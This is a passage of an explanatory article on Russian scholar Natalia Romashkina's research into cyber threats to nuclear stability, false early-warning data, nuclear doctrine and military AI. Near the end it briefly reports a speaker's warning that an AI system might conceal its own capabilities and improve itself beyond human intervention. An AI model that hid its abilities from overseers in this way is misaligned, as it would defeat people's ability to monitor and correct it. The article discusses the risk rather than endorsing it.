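# Natalia Romashkina on information security, nuclear stability and artificial intelligence

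## Who is Natalia Romashkina, and what does she study?

Natalia Petrovna Romashkina is a Russian political scientist who studies information security and how it affects nuclear weapons. She mainly argues that hostile use of computer technology makes war between nuclear-armed states more likely, and that states should respond by adopting binding rules at the United Nations. She works in Moscow at the Primakov National Research Institute of World Economy and International Relations (IMEMO).

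IMEMO belongs to the Russian Academy of Sciences and is named after Yevgeny Primakov, a former director who later became prime minister. According to IMEMO, scientists attended its seventieth-anniversary meeting in April 2026 with diplomats and representatives of law enforcement and the legislature, all long-standing collaborators. The institute is academic but works close to the Russian state. Its Center for International Security deals with arms control, regional conflicts and military technology. Two days before the anniversary, the Center held a workshop on Russia's priorities for the coming review of the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons.

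In the spring of 2026, IMEMO's page for the Center's *Group of Information Security Problems* named Romashkina as head and listed only two staff members, Romashkina and Victor Mizin. IMEMO had also called her head of the group in June 2025, in its notice of the *International Scientific and Practical Conference on Security and Best Practices of Sustainable Development* (2025). *Strategic Review 2025* (Bogdanov, Dobreva and colleagues, 2026), the Center's yearbook, which went to print in January 2026, instead lists her as a senior researcher in the Department for Disarmament and Conflict Resolution Studies and does not mention the group. Both titles could be right, since a group can sit inside a department. "Head of the group" is the best current description, though institutes do not always keep staff pages up to date.

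She holds the Russian degree of candidate of political science, roughly a PhD, and IMEMO gives her the title of professor. RePEc's undated author profile, *Nataliya Romashkina*, puts 41 per cent of her affiliation at IMEMO, 41 per cent at the Higher School of Economics and 11 per cent at the Academy of Military Sciences, with the rest shared by two Moscow universities.

### The terms she uses

Much of the disagreement over her subject is about terminology. The broadest term is information and communication technologies, or ICT. In *Information Technologies and International Security*, Romashkina, Markov and Stefanovich (2023) use it for every way of handling information through computing devices and means of communication, including both text messages and the data link to a missile base. In her part of the book, Romashkina calls ICT an "accommodating" term, which the UN uses on Russia's initiative.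 She adds that Russia's official documents avoid words that begin with "cyber", although Russian technical standards use them often.

The Russian name for the goal is international information security, which Romashkina describes as a condition of the world's information space in which nobody can violate the rights of individuals, society or the state, or unlawfully damage a country's critical information infrastructure. She takes this definition from a Russian state policy document for the period up to 2020. *Chapter 6. International Information Security and Russia's National Interests* gives another official Russian wording; it was published by PIR Center, a Russian research organisation that specialises in nuclear non-proliferation. Under that wording, international information security means that "international peace, security, and stability are maintained" on the basis of international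 law and equal partnership. This second definition emphasises relations among states more than rights and infrastructure, but both cover more than the protection of machines.

Western states prefer the narrower term "cybersecurity", which covers networks, devices and data but largely leaves out what people say over them. Suppose a foreign government pays for online videos that urge another country's citizens to protest in public squares until their president resigns. A cybersecurity officer has nothing to repair, because nobody has broken into a computer and every server works. In Russian usage, the videos are still a threat to information security, because their content may destabilise the state.

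Alexei Arbatov, the arms control specialist who wrote the foreword to the work by Romashkina and colleagues, says that Russia, China and the countries that have joined them see the main danger in the influence of ICT on their own public opinion. He mentions the preparation of "color revolutions", meaning protest movements such as those that brought down governments in Georgia and Ukraine in the 2000s. He says these governments also fear the spread of "alternative information". That term is so broad that it could easily cover ordinary foreign journalism or a domestic opposition group's website.

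Romashkina's co-author Alexey Markov, a computer security specialist, is less comfortable with the Russian term than she is. He writes in the same volume that it can't be defined precisely because countries interpret threats in the information sphere differently for political reasons. In his own chapter, he uses the cybersecurity vocabulary of international standards bodies. He defines cybersecurity as the security of assets in cyberspace, though he concedes that people also disagree about where cyberspace ends.

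Information weapons are technical or psychological means of attack through information systems, such as malware that shuts down a power station or a campaign of false messages meant to cause panic. In 1998, Russia proposed a ban on developing, producing and using them. Romashkina does not always distinguish between "information weapons", "cyber weapons" and "ICT weapons", so readers have to work out whether she means technical or psychological attacks, though she nearly always means technical ones when she writes about nuclear forces.

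Nuclear command and control consists of the people, procedures and communications through which leaders receive warnings and order or withhold a nuclear strike. An early warning system uses satellites and radars to detect missile launches and report them to those leaders, who may then have only minutes to decide. Romashkina worries that an intruder could feed false data into an early warning system or cut the communications used for command and control.

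### From nuclear stability to computers

Judging by her publications, Romashkina studied nuclear stability before she turned to computers. In 2008 she published a 288-page book in Russian, *Strategic Stability in the Modern System of International Relations*. During the Cold War, strategic stability meant that neither side had an incentive to strike first with nuclear weapons. She widened the term to mean the absence of any large-scale war, and she was still citing the book for that definition fifteen years later.

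Information security became central to her work in the following decade. In 2015 she and Andrei Zagorsky, who now heads the disarmament department, edited a Russian collection on information threats in modern conflicts. A second collection, on information security in military and political relations, followed in 2016, as did an English volume on the subject of the first. She also wrote with O. V. Peresypkina about information and psychological influence during the crisis in Ukraine and its lessons for Russia, so her own research covered the psychological half of the Russian concept, which she had also inherited from diplomacy.

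Romashkina's articles from 2017 to 2019 connect the two subjects. In November 2017 she wrote about the "new challenges of the infosphere" to strategic stability for the Russian International Affairs Council, a Moscow think tank. The next year, in *Информационная безопасность как часть проблемы обеспечения стратегической стабильности* ("Information security as part of the problem of ensuring strategic stability"), Romashkina (2018) observed that many states now treat information space as a domain of military confrontation alongside land, sea, air and near-earth space. She considered the systems that control nuclear weapons the most worrying of all military targets. In *Global Military Political Problems in International Informational Security*, Romashkina (2019) discussed military facilities as part of a country's critical infrastructure and presented UN rules of state conduct as one of the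 mechanisms needed to address the threat. That year she also published on "information sovereignty" and, with V. G. Zadremailova, on Chinese information security policy.

In 2020 she, Markov and the IMEMO researcher Dmitry Stefanovich published a 98-page Russian monograph, *International Security, Strategic Stability and Information Technologies*. The 2023 book is its English successor, somewhat longer and partly updated. It reuses tables and figures from the 2020 monograph and adds later events such as the UN agreements of 2021 and the US cybersecurity strategy of March 2023.

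Two articles in IMEMO's journal *World Economy and International Relations*, or MEMO, belong to the same project. Romashkina wrote the first, from December 2020, alone. It covers international information security at the UN. She returns to the subject in chapter 1 of the 2023 book, arguing that the tasks Russia set in 1998 remain unsolved and grow more urgent every year. The second article, from December 2022, has Markov as first author and deals with attribution, or establishing who carried out a cyberattack. Its thesis, given in the title, is that the difficulty of identifying attackers is a factor in international security. Markov develops this in the 2023 book, where he writes that rival blocs reach different conclusions from different evidence, which leads to distrust.

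She has also written for American readers. Her paper "Impact of ICT on the Level of Strategic Stability: A New Format" appeared in a Stimson Center report on dialogue between the American and Russian militaries, according to an undated IMEMO notice, *Article by Natalia Romashkina in the Stimson Center Report*. The Stimson Center is a think tank in Washington. She uses the phrase "new format" again in her part of the 2023 book, where she argues that the great powers now recognise at the highest level a problem that sceptics had recently thought not worth discussing.

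After Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022, she published on satellites in wartime and on legal control of cyber weapons. She then called for talks in "Resuming the Dialogue on Strategic Stability: New Threats and New Approaches", which appeared on 10 August 2024, according to IMEMO's *Article by Natalia Romashkina in the "International Affairs" magazine* (2024). Her most recent major publication is the chapter on artificial intelligence in military affairs in *Strategic Review 2025*, written with Stefanovich. Its claims are attributed to both of them because Bogdanov and colleagues don't specify who wrote which part.

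### Who wrote what in the 2023 monograph

Romashkina's name comes first on the cover of the 2023 book, but she wrote less than half of the text. She and her colleagues divided the work as follows.

| Part | Author | Subject |
|---|---|---|
| Foreword | Alexei Arbatov | The political dispute and the prospects for agreement |
| Introduction and conclusion | No individual credit | Overview and joint recommendations |
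| Chapter 1 | Romashkina | International information security, the UN, military problems, Russian law |
| Chapter 2 | Markov | Flaws in software and ways to certify it |
| Chapter 3 | Stefanovich | Supercomputers |
| Section 4.1 | Romashkina | Strategic stability in the age of ICT |
| Section 4.2 | Stefanovich | Interference with nuclear forces |
| Section 4.3 | Markov | Attribution of cyberattacks |

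The three have different specialties. Markov is a professor at Bauman Moscow State Technical University with a doctorate in technical sciences, and his chapters contain the book's material on software standards and vulnerability counts. Stefanovich examines which launchers and command posts an intruder could reach and by what route. He also wrote the book's longest discussion of artificial intelligence in nuclear forces; Romashkina gives the subject only a few lines in section 4.1.

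### How she works

Romashkina's evidence comes mostly from official documents. Of the 32 footnotes in chapter 1 of the 2023 book, 19 cite UN documents: resolutions, letters from governments and reports of expert groups. She compares successive drafts to see which Russian proposals survived, and she tabulates the votes on Russia's information security resolutions from 1998 to 2019. This work is careful and useful, and a reader can check it line by line. Her assessments are more one-sided. When she judges how a negotiation went, she often relies on "Russian participants" and seldom gives American or European participants as much space.

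She then lists and classifies the dangers. A table in chapter 1 sets out two threats to military facilities, the signs of each, and the means of carrying them out, from "logic bombs" to making commanders doubt their own equipment. Section 4.1 lists twelve factors that weaken strategic stability, from American missile defence to a fading fear of nuclear war, but she gives them no weights. She calls for quantitative ways to assess stability and says that states must first agree on criteria, but she does not supply a scale of her own. The lists don't show how likely any of these dangers is.

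Romashkina does not run experiments or test military systems. She writes about those systems using open sources such as Russian Defence Ministry announcements and press reports. This is normal for a civilian scholar, since no nuclear power lets outsiders probe its command networks, but it makes sourcing important. The book falls short of the motto its authors adopt in the introduction, "I believe nothing without proof and leave nothing without proof". Romashkina writes that attacks on critical infrastructure are growing "exponentially" but offers no data, and for the estimate that more than 30 states have offensive cyber weapons, she cites her own 2017 article.

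Some of the material is also out of date. In Section 4.1 of a 2023 book, Russia's missile forces are still "expected to be fully digital by 2020". The section's table of states with ballistic missiles includes Serbia and Montenegro, a country that ceased to exist in 2006. These slips do not affect her main argument, but they are a reason to check any figure before repeating it.

The last step is advice, usually to the Russian government. In chapter 1 she discusses ten problems in the country's information security, among them unclear laws, a shortage of specialists and dependence on foreign software and hardware. To address them, she proposes an Information Security Strategy for Russia. She distinguishes this from a doctrine, which she describes as a body of guiding principles. The strategy would include stages, measurable targets and a system of financing.

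## How does she think cyberattacks could lead to nuclear war?

In the most dangerous path Romashkina describes, leaders receive false information, believe it and order a launch. She also describes two slower paths. States may build more nuclear weapons because they fear that an intruder could disable the ones they have, or they may come to rely on nuclear threats to deter cyberattacks. Her argument starts from an unusually broad idea of strategic stability.

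### A wider meaning of stability

Karasev (2020) notes in *Cyber Factors of Strategic Stability* that the United States and the Soviet Union adopted the Cold War definition of strategic stability in a joint statement of June 1990. That definition is based on incentives to strike first. If each side could still destroy the other after suffering a surprise attack, neither would gain by striking first. Analysts can study this before a crisis by estimating how many missiles and submarines would survive.

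Romashkina considers this definition still relevant but includes it in a broader one of her own, from the 2008 book, which treats the world's military and political relations as a single system. That system is stable if it avoids large-scale war for a set period despite constant disturbances. In a 2019 article for the Russian International Affairs Council, she placed herself between those who hold to the Cold War concept and those who want a radically new one.

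The wider definition covers more actors and more causes of war. It can include China, which has stayed out of nuclear disarmament, as well as satellites, conventional missiles and public attitudes. Karasev, her colleague at IMEMO, starts from the 1990 definition but gives a good reason to widen it. He argues that a small country, or even a non-state group, could become a great cyber power. If such a group can interfere with nuclear command systems, it affects stability without being bound by any arms control agreement.

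The wider definition also makes stability harder to measure, because nobody can confirm that a period was free of war until it is over. The year 1962 ended without a large-scale war, so by her definition the system was stable, although the Cuban missile crisis had brought the superpowers close to one. Romashkina partly deals with this by referring to a "level" of stability, which is higher when large-scale war is less likely. But neither the 2019 article nor the 2023 chapter gives a scale for measuring this level. She writes only that stability must not fall below what is "necessary and sufficient", and she blames the United States for ending talks on common criteria in the 1990s.

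Savelyev (2023), another IMEMO scholar, rejects this wider definition altogether. He argues in *Nuclear Deterrence, Strategic Stability, Missile Defense* that strategic stability derives from nuclear deterrence and applies only to military-strategic relations between Russia and the United States. Romashkina (2022) conceded in *Impact of ICT on the Level of Strategic Stability* that the two governments also had no common understanding of the term when they resumed talks in 2021, and so brought different priorities to them.

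### Her twelve factors

The twelve destabilising factors in her 2023 chapter fall into four groups:

- **International order:** the end of the two-bloc world and the rise of China, the decay of arms control treaties, and the spread of missiles and nuclear weapons to more states.
- **Doctrine:** nuclear powers' lower thresholds for nuclear use, and NATO's decision that a cyberattack can trigger Article 5, its mutual defence clause.
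- **Weapons:** American missile defence, precise conventional weapons, launchers that can carry either nuclear or conventional warheads, low-yield nuclear warheads, anti-satellite weapons, and the possible militarisation of space.
- **Psychology:** a loss of the fear of nuclear war among the public and political elites.

Her 2019 list was nearly the same, but it included the growing number of local wars, which she later replaced with NATO's doctrines. In 2019 she also attributed the loss of fear to "Western society and its political elites", but she did not single out the West in the 2023 version.

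Much of the list matches what Russian officials were already saying. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2018), the Russian defence establishment began voicing concern in the years after 2002 about conventional weapons capable of a disarming strike, advanced cyberwarfare, weapons in space and the arsenals of third countries. This overlap may explain why the list has a separate entry for American missile defence but none that names a Russian weapon or decision, though it doesn't make Romashkina wrong.

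She claims that the hostile use of ICT makes all of these factors worse. For some of them, the mechanism is easy to see. If a launcher can carry nuclear or conventional warheads, the other side needs good information to judge which is coming, and an intruder could corrupt it. Anti-satellite tools could blind part of an early warning system. For the psychological factor, she argues that ICT lets a government influence a huge audience quickly and cheaply, which helps to spread the belief that a small nuclear war can be won.

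She does not explain how ICT aggravates other factors. Low-yield warheads may tempt leaders because their explosions are smaller, regardless of ICT. She also does not explain how ICT worsened the loss of the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, which the United States left in 2002. In 2019 she made the stronger claim that all the factors "are due to" the development of ICT, which can hardly be true of the rise of China. Her 2023 claim that ICT aggravates them is easier to defend but still too sweeping.

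### Weapons that may not work

Romashkina thinks it increasingly likely that cyberattacks could disable or destroy nuclear weapons. She thinks governments might use this danger as a pretext to cut their arsenals faster, but are more likely to modernise on a large scale and build more sophisticated, better protected systems, which could start an arms race.

Fear of cyberattacks could lead to an arms race. A government that needs 50 working missiles to deter an attack, and fears that a cyberattack could disable half its force, has a reason to build 100. Its rival may then build more too. Romashkina also notes growing interest in "left of launch" strategies, which aim to stop an enemy's missiles before they leave the ground. If one country prepared such a defence, its rival could easily think it was preparing a first strike.

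In the book by Romashkina and colleagues, Stefanovich describes another danger, which could arise much faster. A nuclear power that fears losing contact with its forces might let lower-ranking commanders launch on their own authority, which would increase the number of people who could act on a false alarm. He is thinking especially of states other than Russia and the United States, because those states could lose their whole deterrent if their chain of command were severed.

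Stefanovich also argues that the fear of attack has a benefit, because a government that expects intruders has an incentive to protect its nuclear control networks against everyone. He thinks this generally helps stability, whereas Romashkina treats better protected systems as part of a possible arms race. Which of them is right depends on whether governments buy more secure communications or extra warheads, since only the warheads threaten a neighbour.

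Romashkina makes a similar argument about diplomacy in her 2022 paper. She reasons that new technology adds uncertainty and raises the risk of nuclear war, but that states will compromise once they recognize that they are equally vulnerable. She calls this compromise "necessary and inevitable". The paper is dated February 2022, the month Russia launched its full-scale invasion of Ukraine. In the 2023 book she reports that the United States withdrew that year from the 2021 cyber agreements, and she blames Washington. Both countries remained vulnerable, but they did not reach the compromise she had predicted.

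### A launch ordered by mistake

Romashkina's central concern is an "erroneously authorised" launch, in which the people entitled to order a launch, rather than hackers, do so through the proper procedure because they believe something false. She says an intruder might interfere with the early warning system, the communications of missile command posts, or the electronic systems that control the weapons.

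Interference could also do harm without causing a false alarm. Commanders might lose confidence in their equipment or be unable to signal restraint to the other side. Romashkina argues that a crisis would then have fewer steps between the first clash and nuclear use. An attacker could also disguise the operation as someone else's, which would add to the confusion.

The risk of a mistaken nuclear launch is older than computer networks. Romashkina points out that both the United States and Russia have had technical failures and human errors that could have provoked a launch, and that the probability of a mistaken one is never zero. The figures that follow illustrate how tampering could add to this risk, but they do not describe any real warning system.

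Suppose that the chance of a real attack in a given period is 1 in 10,000, and that the sensors catch 99 per cent of attacks and raise a false alarm in 1 of every 1,000 periods without an attack. Over a million periods there would be 100 attacks. The sensors would catch 99 of them and raise about 1,000 false alarms, so about 9 per cent of alarms would be real. If tampering raised the false alarm rate to 1 in 100, there would be about 10,000 false alarms, and only about 1 per cent of alarms would be real.

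Leaders who don't know about the tampering will think the alarm is nine times as likely to be real as it is. If they suspect tampering, they may doubt a true alarm and fail to respond in time. A rival who expects them to hesitate then has a stronger incentive to strike first, which the Cold War definition of stability was meant to exclude. Suspicion could have this effect even if nobody had tampered with the system.

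Few leaders would launch on a 9 per cent chance, but an alarm is more likely to be real in a crisis. If the chance of a real attack rises to 1 in 100, an alarm is real about 91 per cent of the time when the system is untouched, and 50 per cent of the time when it has been tampered with. Leaders who had not discovered the tampering would feel nearly certain they were under attack when the chance was only 50 per cent.

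A second source of warning makes an alarm much more reliable. Karasev notes that the Russian and American systems both have a ground-based part and a space-based part. Suppose leaders wait until both parts signal an attack. If each part performs as in the original example and their errors are independent, a double alarm is real about 99 per cent of the time, even with the peacetime odds. Tampering with one part lowers this only to about 91 per cent. But an intruder who could corrupt both parts at once would remove most of this protection, because the errors would no longer be independent.

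Romashkina's technical suggestion is quantum cryptography, a way of protecting messages that reveals when someone has intercepted them. It could make a communications line safer, but it would not help if the information were false before it was sent.

### Nuclear threats against cyberattacks

The remaining problem Romashkina raises is the role nuclear weapons might play in preventing attacks on military and other critical infrastructure. In 2023 she wrote that this problem "looks purely theoretical" so far but might become more acute. Stefanovich's section of the same book suggests that it was already more than theoretical.

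Russia published its *Basic Principles of State Policy on Nuclear Deterrence* in June 2020. Under paragraph 19c, Russia may consider using nuclear weapons if an adversary attacks critical government or military sites and the damage would undermine the response of Russia's nuclear forces. The paragraph does not mention computers, but Stefanovich reports a wide consensus among Russian experts that it covers cyberattacks and that the sites include command posts and early warning systems. President Vladimir Putin approved a revised version in November 2024. The revision kept this condition and loosened a separate one on conventional attacks, which no longer have to threaten the existence of the state.

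The United States has taken a position similar to Russia's. Stefanovich points out that its 2018 Nuclear Posture Review counted attacks on nuclear forces and their command and warning systems among "significant non-nuclear strategic attacks". France keeps its position deliberately ambiguous. He found no sign that Britain would count a cyberattack on its nuclear systems among the extreme threats that its nuclear weapons are meant to deter.

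The Russian condition is narrower than the problem Romashkina describes. A cyberattack on a power grid would meet it only if the damage also hampered a nuclear response. The case for such a threat, within those limits, is that it may deter rivals from breaking into nuclear command networks.

The argument against treating interference with command networks as grounds for nuclear use is that a government may not know what an intruder intends. Stefanovich explains that the same software can gather information or prepare for sabotage, and that an intruder can later replace a harmless program with a destructive one. A government that finds foreign software in its command network during a crisis may therefore assume the worst and retaliate with more than a cyberattack. It may also blame the wrong country. Either error is far more dangerous if its doctrine allows a nuclear response.

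### How real is the danger?

In 2019 Romashkina called the influence of ICT on decisions about nuclear use the most serious threat that exists, "not in theory but in fact". In 2023 she called the danger of false information the most serious threat, "though still unlikely". The two statements are compatible, because a danger can be both real and unlikely, but the 2019 statement is more alarming.

Her most specific example does not hold up. She writes that cyber interference with an American military satellite was detected for the first time in June 2018. She attributes this to the security company Symantec and says that code planted in the control software made it possible to change the satellite's orbit and intercept sensitive data. Her footnote cites a report by the Russian news agency TASS, whose headline refers to an attack on satellite operators in the United States and Asia.

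Karasev, citing Symantec's own report, gives a more modest account. Symantec had identified a series of attacks, known as Thrip, whose targets included systems that control satellites and monitor their data. This suggested that the attackers might want to disrupt spacecraft as well as spy. Karasev does not mention a military satellite or a change of orbit. The episode is worrying evidence that intruders are interested in satellite control, but it does not show that anyone interfered with a military satellite.

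Karasev offers better evidence for Romashkina's general concern. He cites a 2018 report in which the US Government Accountability Office found critical vulnerabilities in almost all the major weapons programmes that underwent operational tests between 2012 and 2017. Officials told *The New York Times* that these included two weapons then in development, a new missile submarine and a new land-based nuclear missile. He adds that keeping a system off public networks no longer guarantees its safety, because malware has reached Iran's isolated nuclear facilities. Old, custom-built equipment has offered some protection, but Russia and the United States are replacing it.

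Finding a vulnerability in a test falls far short of showing that a false warning could deceive a president. Karasev discusses many of the same dangers as Romashkina, including mistaken launches, disguised attacks and the added risks of artificial intelligence, but he is more cautious about what can be known. Secrecy makes the overall threat to nuclear command systems hard to assess, and there is no accumulated experience of using the new technologies in them. He concludes that any assessment of their effect "can only be hypothetical".

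## What does she say about artificial intelligence?

Romashkina has said little about artificial intelligence (AI) on her own. In 2019 and 2023 she treated military AI, in a single sentence each time, as one more computer system that an enemy could attack. Her 2026 chapter with Stefanovich discusses AI much more broadly, but it leaves out the danger of attack that she had stressed before.

### AI as a target

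In her 2019 article for the Russian International Affairs Council, Romashkina mentions AI in one sentence. She writes that robotic strike weapons, military AI, machine learning and automated decision-making worsen the threats to nuclear forces, because such systems "may be subject to ICT attacks". She uses nearly the same sentence in section 4.1 of the 2023 book by Romashkina and colleagues. Her table of threats to military facilities in chapter 1 also has an entry for AI. In the same chapter, she names AI among the technologies that Russian law has not kept up with, though her example concerns personal data.

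The idea is sound but incomplete. If a general relies on software to tell warheads from decoys, an intruder who alters the software can mislead the general without touching a missile. But an intruder can also tamper with a radar or a radio link, and Romashkina does not explain what AI changes. One possible answer, which she does not give, is that engineers can read the rules in an ordinary program, while a trained model's behaviour depends on millions of numbers that nobody can check line by line. Tampering with a model may therefore be harder to find.

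In her longest passage on AI, about a page, Romashkina proposes a peaceful use for it. The UN Institute for Disarmament Research runs a website to which governments could send statements on how international law applies to ICT. Because prose is harder to compare than figures, she suggests using machine learning to turn the statements into structured data. The software would sort them by theme, pick out the main concepts and count how often words occur. Researchers could then compare the results with discussions at conferences, which might reveal worries that governments leave out of their official statements.

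Suppose 60 governments filed statements, and the software found that 35 accept a right of self-defence against cyberattacks, 10 reject it and 15 do not mention it. This would be a useful summary of the dispute for diplomats, but they would not know whether the 15 were undecided or hiding their views. Current language models can easily sort the statements, so the value of the proposal depends mostly on what governments are willing to file. Romashkina recognised this difficulty and doubted that anyone could keep politics out of the data entirely.

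### Stefanovich on AI and early warning

Stefanovich's section on AI in the book by Romashkina and colleagues is about three pages long. He considers early warning a critical area for AI. Software could combine data from many sensors, assess the size and source of an attack, predict the damage and suggest a response. It could also help commanders move their forces out of the way of a strike and plan retaliation.

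These benefits create a danger, because the more a command relies on automatic analysis, the more a rival gains by feeding it false data. The rival may not need to break into a network, since deceiving a sensor can be enough. If a program has learned to recognise a missile launch by a certain pattern of heat, for example, anyone who can imitate that pattern can fool it. Stefanovich notes that such deception is almost as old as nuclear weapons. One defence from the late 1940s was a ground transmitter that could confuse a bomb's radar altimeter and set the bomb off at the wrong moment.

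He also worries that officers who use these systems may formally assess the situation and make the decision, but rely so heavily on the machine's data that they only approve what it proposes.

On 26 September 1983, the Soviet early warning system reported five American missiles in flight. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, judged this a false alarm, partly because a real attack was unlikely to begin with only five missiles. He was right; the satellites had detected sunlight on clouds, not launches. An officer who sees only a program's combined verdict has much less evidence to check it against than Petrov had.

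Full automation would remove the officer. Stefanovich thinks automatic nuclear retaliation is technically feasible and that a government might well adopt it if strategic stability broke down quickly. He writes that, combined with hostile interference, it would pose "completely apocalyptic risks". He also imagines rival autonomous systems colliding by accident, and an underwater nuclear drone going out of control after a cyberattack. His source for the drone is a report on Russia's Poseidon, so he counts a Russian weapon among the dangers, whereas Romashkina's list of twelve destabilising factors includes none.

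### The joint chapter and the war in Gaza

"Artificial Intelligence in Military Affairs", Romashkina and Stefanovich's chapter in the yearbook by Bogdanov and colleagues, is 16 pages long in English. Much of it lists equipment. They describe Skynode S, a small computer that lets Ukrainian drones steer by sight when jamming cuts off satellite and radio guidance, and an AI co-pilot that Russia's Su-57 fighter received in 2025. They also mention Project Maven, American software for analysing drone video, which they say is being tested in Ukraine. They regard the United States as the leader in autonomous weapons.

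The catalogue is not very reliable. The authors describe some of the ground robots as remote-controlled, so these examples show little about AI. One of them, the THeMIS infantry vehicle, is Estonian, but the authors label it German. They also swap the roles of two Russian machines, although the Uran-6 clears mines and the Uran-14 fights fires.

Their discussion of Gaza is better developed. Since 2023 the Israeli military has used an AI system called The Gospel to pick targets there. Citing various sources, Romashkina and Stefanovich say it produces between 3,000 and 15,000 targets a month. A commander on duty reviews each target and makes the final decision, but they doubt that a person can examine so many properly or judge the risk to civilians. The figures support their doubt, since they amount to a new target about every 14 minutes, day and night, at the low end and every three minutes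 at the high end. Stefanovich had described the same problem for nuclear command in 2023.

Their evidence on the results is weaker. They argue that the facts disprove Israel's claims of precision and write that more than 50,000 civilians had died in Gaza by May 2025. Their source is a TASS report of figures from Gaza's health ministry, but its headline gives total deaths, and the ministry does not separate civilians from fighters. They also acknowledge that Israel does not rely on The Gospel alone, so the total cannot show how many deaths the system contributed to. Their point about overloaded reviewers does not depend on the death toll.

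### Finding hidden missiles

Romashkina and Stefanovich write that Russia's Strategic Rocket Forces are using advances in AI to develop onboard control systems for weapons and decision support for commanders. The aims they list for AI in nuclear forces are to improve early warning and logistics, strengthen command networks, make patrol routes safer and plan strikes.

They think the greatest threat may come from AI that helps an enemy find nuclear forces in real time. Mobile launchers and submarines survive because an enemy does not know where they are. Large satellite networks now collect more images than people could study, but software can search them quickly.

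Suppose a country has 100 mobile launchers and needs 20 of them to survive an attack. If its rival can track and destroy 30, 70 remain and deterrence holds. If AI lets the rival track and destroy 90, only 10 remain. The rival then has a reason to strike first in a crisis, and the country has a reason to launch before it loses its force. Stability declines, even in the narrow Cold War sense, without anyone hacking anything. This argument is an important addition to Romashkina's earlier work, in which AI mattered only because someone might attack it.

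The authors add, however, that an attacker who finds a launcher also needs weapons that can reach remote bases quickly, because the launcher may drive away before the missile arrives. They point to Ukraine's 2025 operation against Russian long-range bombers and Israel's strikes on Iranian missile and nuclear sites the same year. In both cases, the attacker activated remotely controlled weapons close to the target. Such attacks remove much of the protection that distance used to give.

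AI can also help the defender. Romashkina and Stefanovich argue that better analysis of intelligence makes it much harder to prepare a disarming strike in secret, and that software can plan patrol routes to avoid detection. They don't estimate whether hiding or finding will improve faster. According to the unsigned introduction to the yearbook by Bogdanov and colleagues, AI could strengthen strategic stability or undermine it, and has more potential to do either than other breakthrough technologies.

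As one remedy, the authors suggest autonomous command systems, which they say could ensure that orders to use nuclear weapons get through under any conditions. Such a system could make deterrence more credible, because an enemy could not prevent retaliation by destroying the command network. Delivering an order is also different from deciding to give one. But the proposal deserves more caution than the authors give it. A system that can deliver orders after its commanders have lost contact is an attractive target for false data, and the authors do not repeat Stefanovich's 2023 warning about interference with automated retaliation.

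### Errors that need no attacker

Because Romashkina usually treats AI as a target, she overlooks the simpler danger that the software may be wrong even when nobody has tampered with it. Early warning is an especially hard case. Engineers can train a program to recognise tanks with thousands of pictures of real tanks, but they have no recordings of a real nuclear attack. They would have to rely on tests, exercises and simulations, and the program might mistake an unusual but innocent event for an attack if its training data included nothing similar.

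The remedies for this are testing the program under unfamiliar conditions, keeping sensors independent, and training officers to question its results. Better defences against intruders would not solve it, because a perfectly secure network would still pass on the program's mistake and might make officers more confident in the result.

In the joint chapter, Romashkina and Stefanovich recognise such errors on the battlefield, writing of "inevitable abnormalities" in target recognition at this stage of AI development. They don't apply the point to nuclear early warning, where a mistake could be far worse, and they don't discuss hacked or deceived AI. A reader also needs the 2023 book to see both parts of the problem.

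Another Russian specialist, Yulia Tseshkovskaya of PIR Center's advisory board, warned that an AI system might surpass human intelligence and conceal the fact. It could then improve itself faster than people could follow, until it was too late to intervene. She was speaking at a seminar described in the centre's *Artificial Intelligence in the Context of International Security* (2025). This danger is much more speculative than a faulty alarm, and it falls outside Romashkina's scheme, in which the hostile party is always a state, a group or a person.

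### Human control over nuclear weapons

Governments have concentrated on keeping people in charge of the decision to launch. When President Xi Jinping met President Joe Biden in Lima in November 2024, China supported the general principle that humans should control decisions on the use of nuclear weapons. Romashkina and Stefanovich report this but criticise the Biden administration's wider effort to win international support for human control. They think it overlooked some possible consequences of AI for nuclear forces, but they do not say which.

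Stefanovich (2025), in *Disruptive Technologies as a Source of Strategic Destabilization*, had put the criticism more sharply. He accused Washington of trying to impose its own views on a very sensitive field, which he called "rather cynical" because the United States was itself interested in using AI in nuclear command. He cited the head of US Strategic Command, who had said that AI would enhance nuclear command, and a contract for Anduril to supply software for exchanging and processing military satellite data, including early-warning data.

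The charge of cynicism is not convincing by itself, because a government can use AI to sort satellite data and still insist that a person decides whether to launch. Russia takes much the same position. Romashkina and Stefanovich quote the commander of the Strategic Rocket Forces, Sergei Karakaev, who said in December 2024 that replacing humans in nuclear decisions was "currently inappropriate", wording that leaves room for a change of mind. They add that Russian doctrine reserves the decision for the president.

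Stefanovich raises a stronger objection in his footnote to the same passage, where he mentions Lavender, another system Israel has used to designate targets in Gaza, as an example of people approving what AI suggests. If a president has only a few minutes and one AI assessment, a rule that the president must decide may not protect anyone. A useful rule would also have to cover what the president sees, where the data came from and how much time remains to question it. Stefanovich partly addresses this by asking for more openness about how operators, decision-support software and weapons interact. He thinks a complete ban on autonomy in weapons is unrealistic.

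Romashkina and Stefanovich want a multilateral dialogue in which states would exchange good practice on putting AI into strategic weapons, explain how they see the consequences of each other's programmes and agree on common terms. Exchanging good practice looks difficult, since no nuclear power is eager to show rivals how its command software works. Agreeing on terms would be easier and still useful, because governments that promise "human control" can mean anything from a person who studies the evidence to a person who presses a button. Stefanovich adds that governments could declare on their own what they consider acceptable and what would lead to rapid escalation. Despite his complaint about cynicism, he cites an American initiative on the responsible military use of AI as an example of a good enough first step.

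These proposals are much more modest than the binding UN rules Romashkina wants for information weapons. One reason, given in the introduction to the yearbook by Bogdanov and colleagues, is that traditional methods of arms control do not work for AI. Inspectors can count missile launchers but not copies of a program, and an update can change what a weapon does after an inspection. Malware poses the same difficulty, however, and Romashkina does not explain why a treaty could control malware if it could not control AI.

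## What rules does she want from the United Nations, and could they work?

Romashkina wants states to turn their voluntary rules on ICT into binding law and to build an arms control regime that would protect nuclear forces from cyberattack. Diplomats have discussed the subject at the UN since 1998 and have produced several agreed reports and a permanent forum, but no treaty. Her narrower proposals about nuclear forces look partly workable, but the limits she wants on offensive tools do not.

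### From a proposed ban to voluntary norms

In chapter 1 of her book with colleagues, Romashkina begins her account with Russia's 1998 proposal that the American and Russian presidents call for a ban on information weapons. The United States agreed only to a general sentence about the good and bad sides of the information revolution. Three weeks later, Russia sent a draft resolution to the UN.

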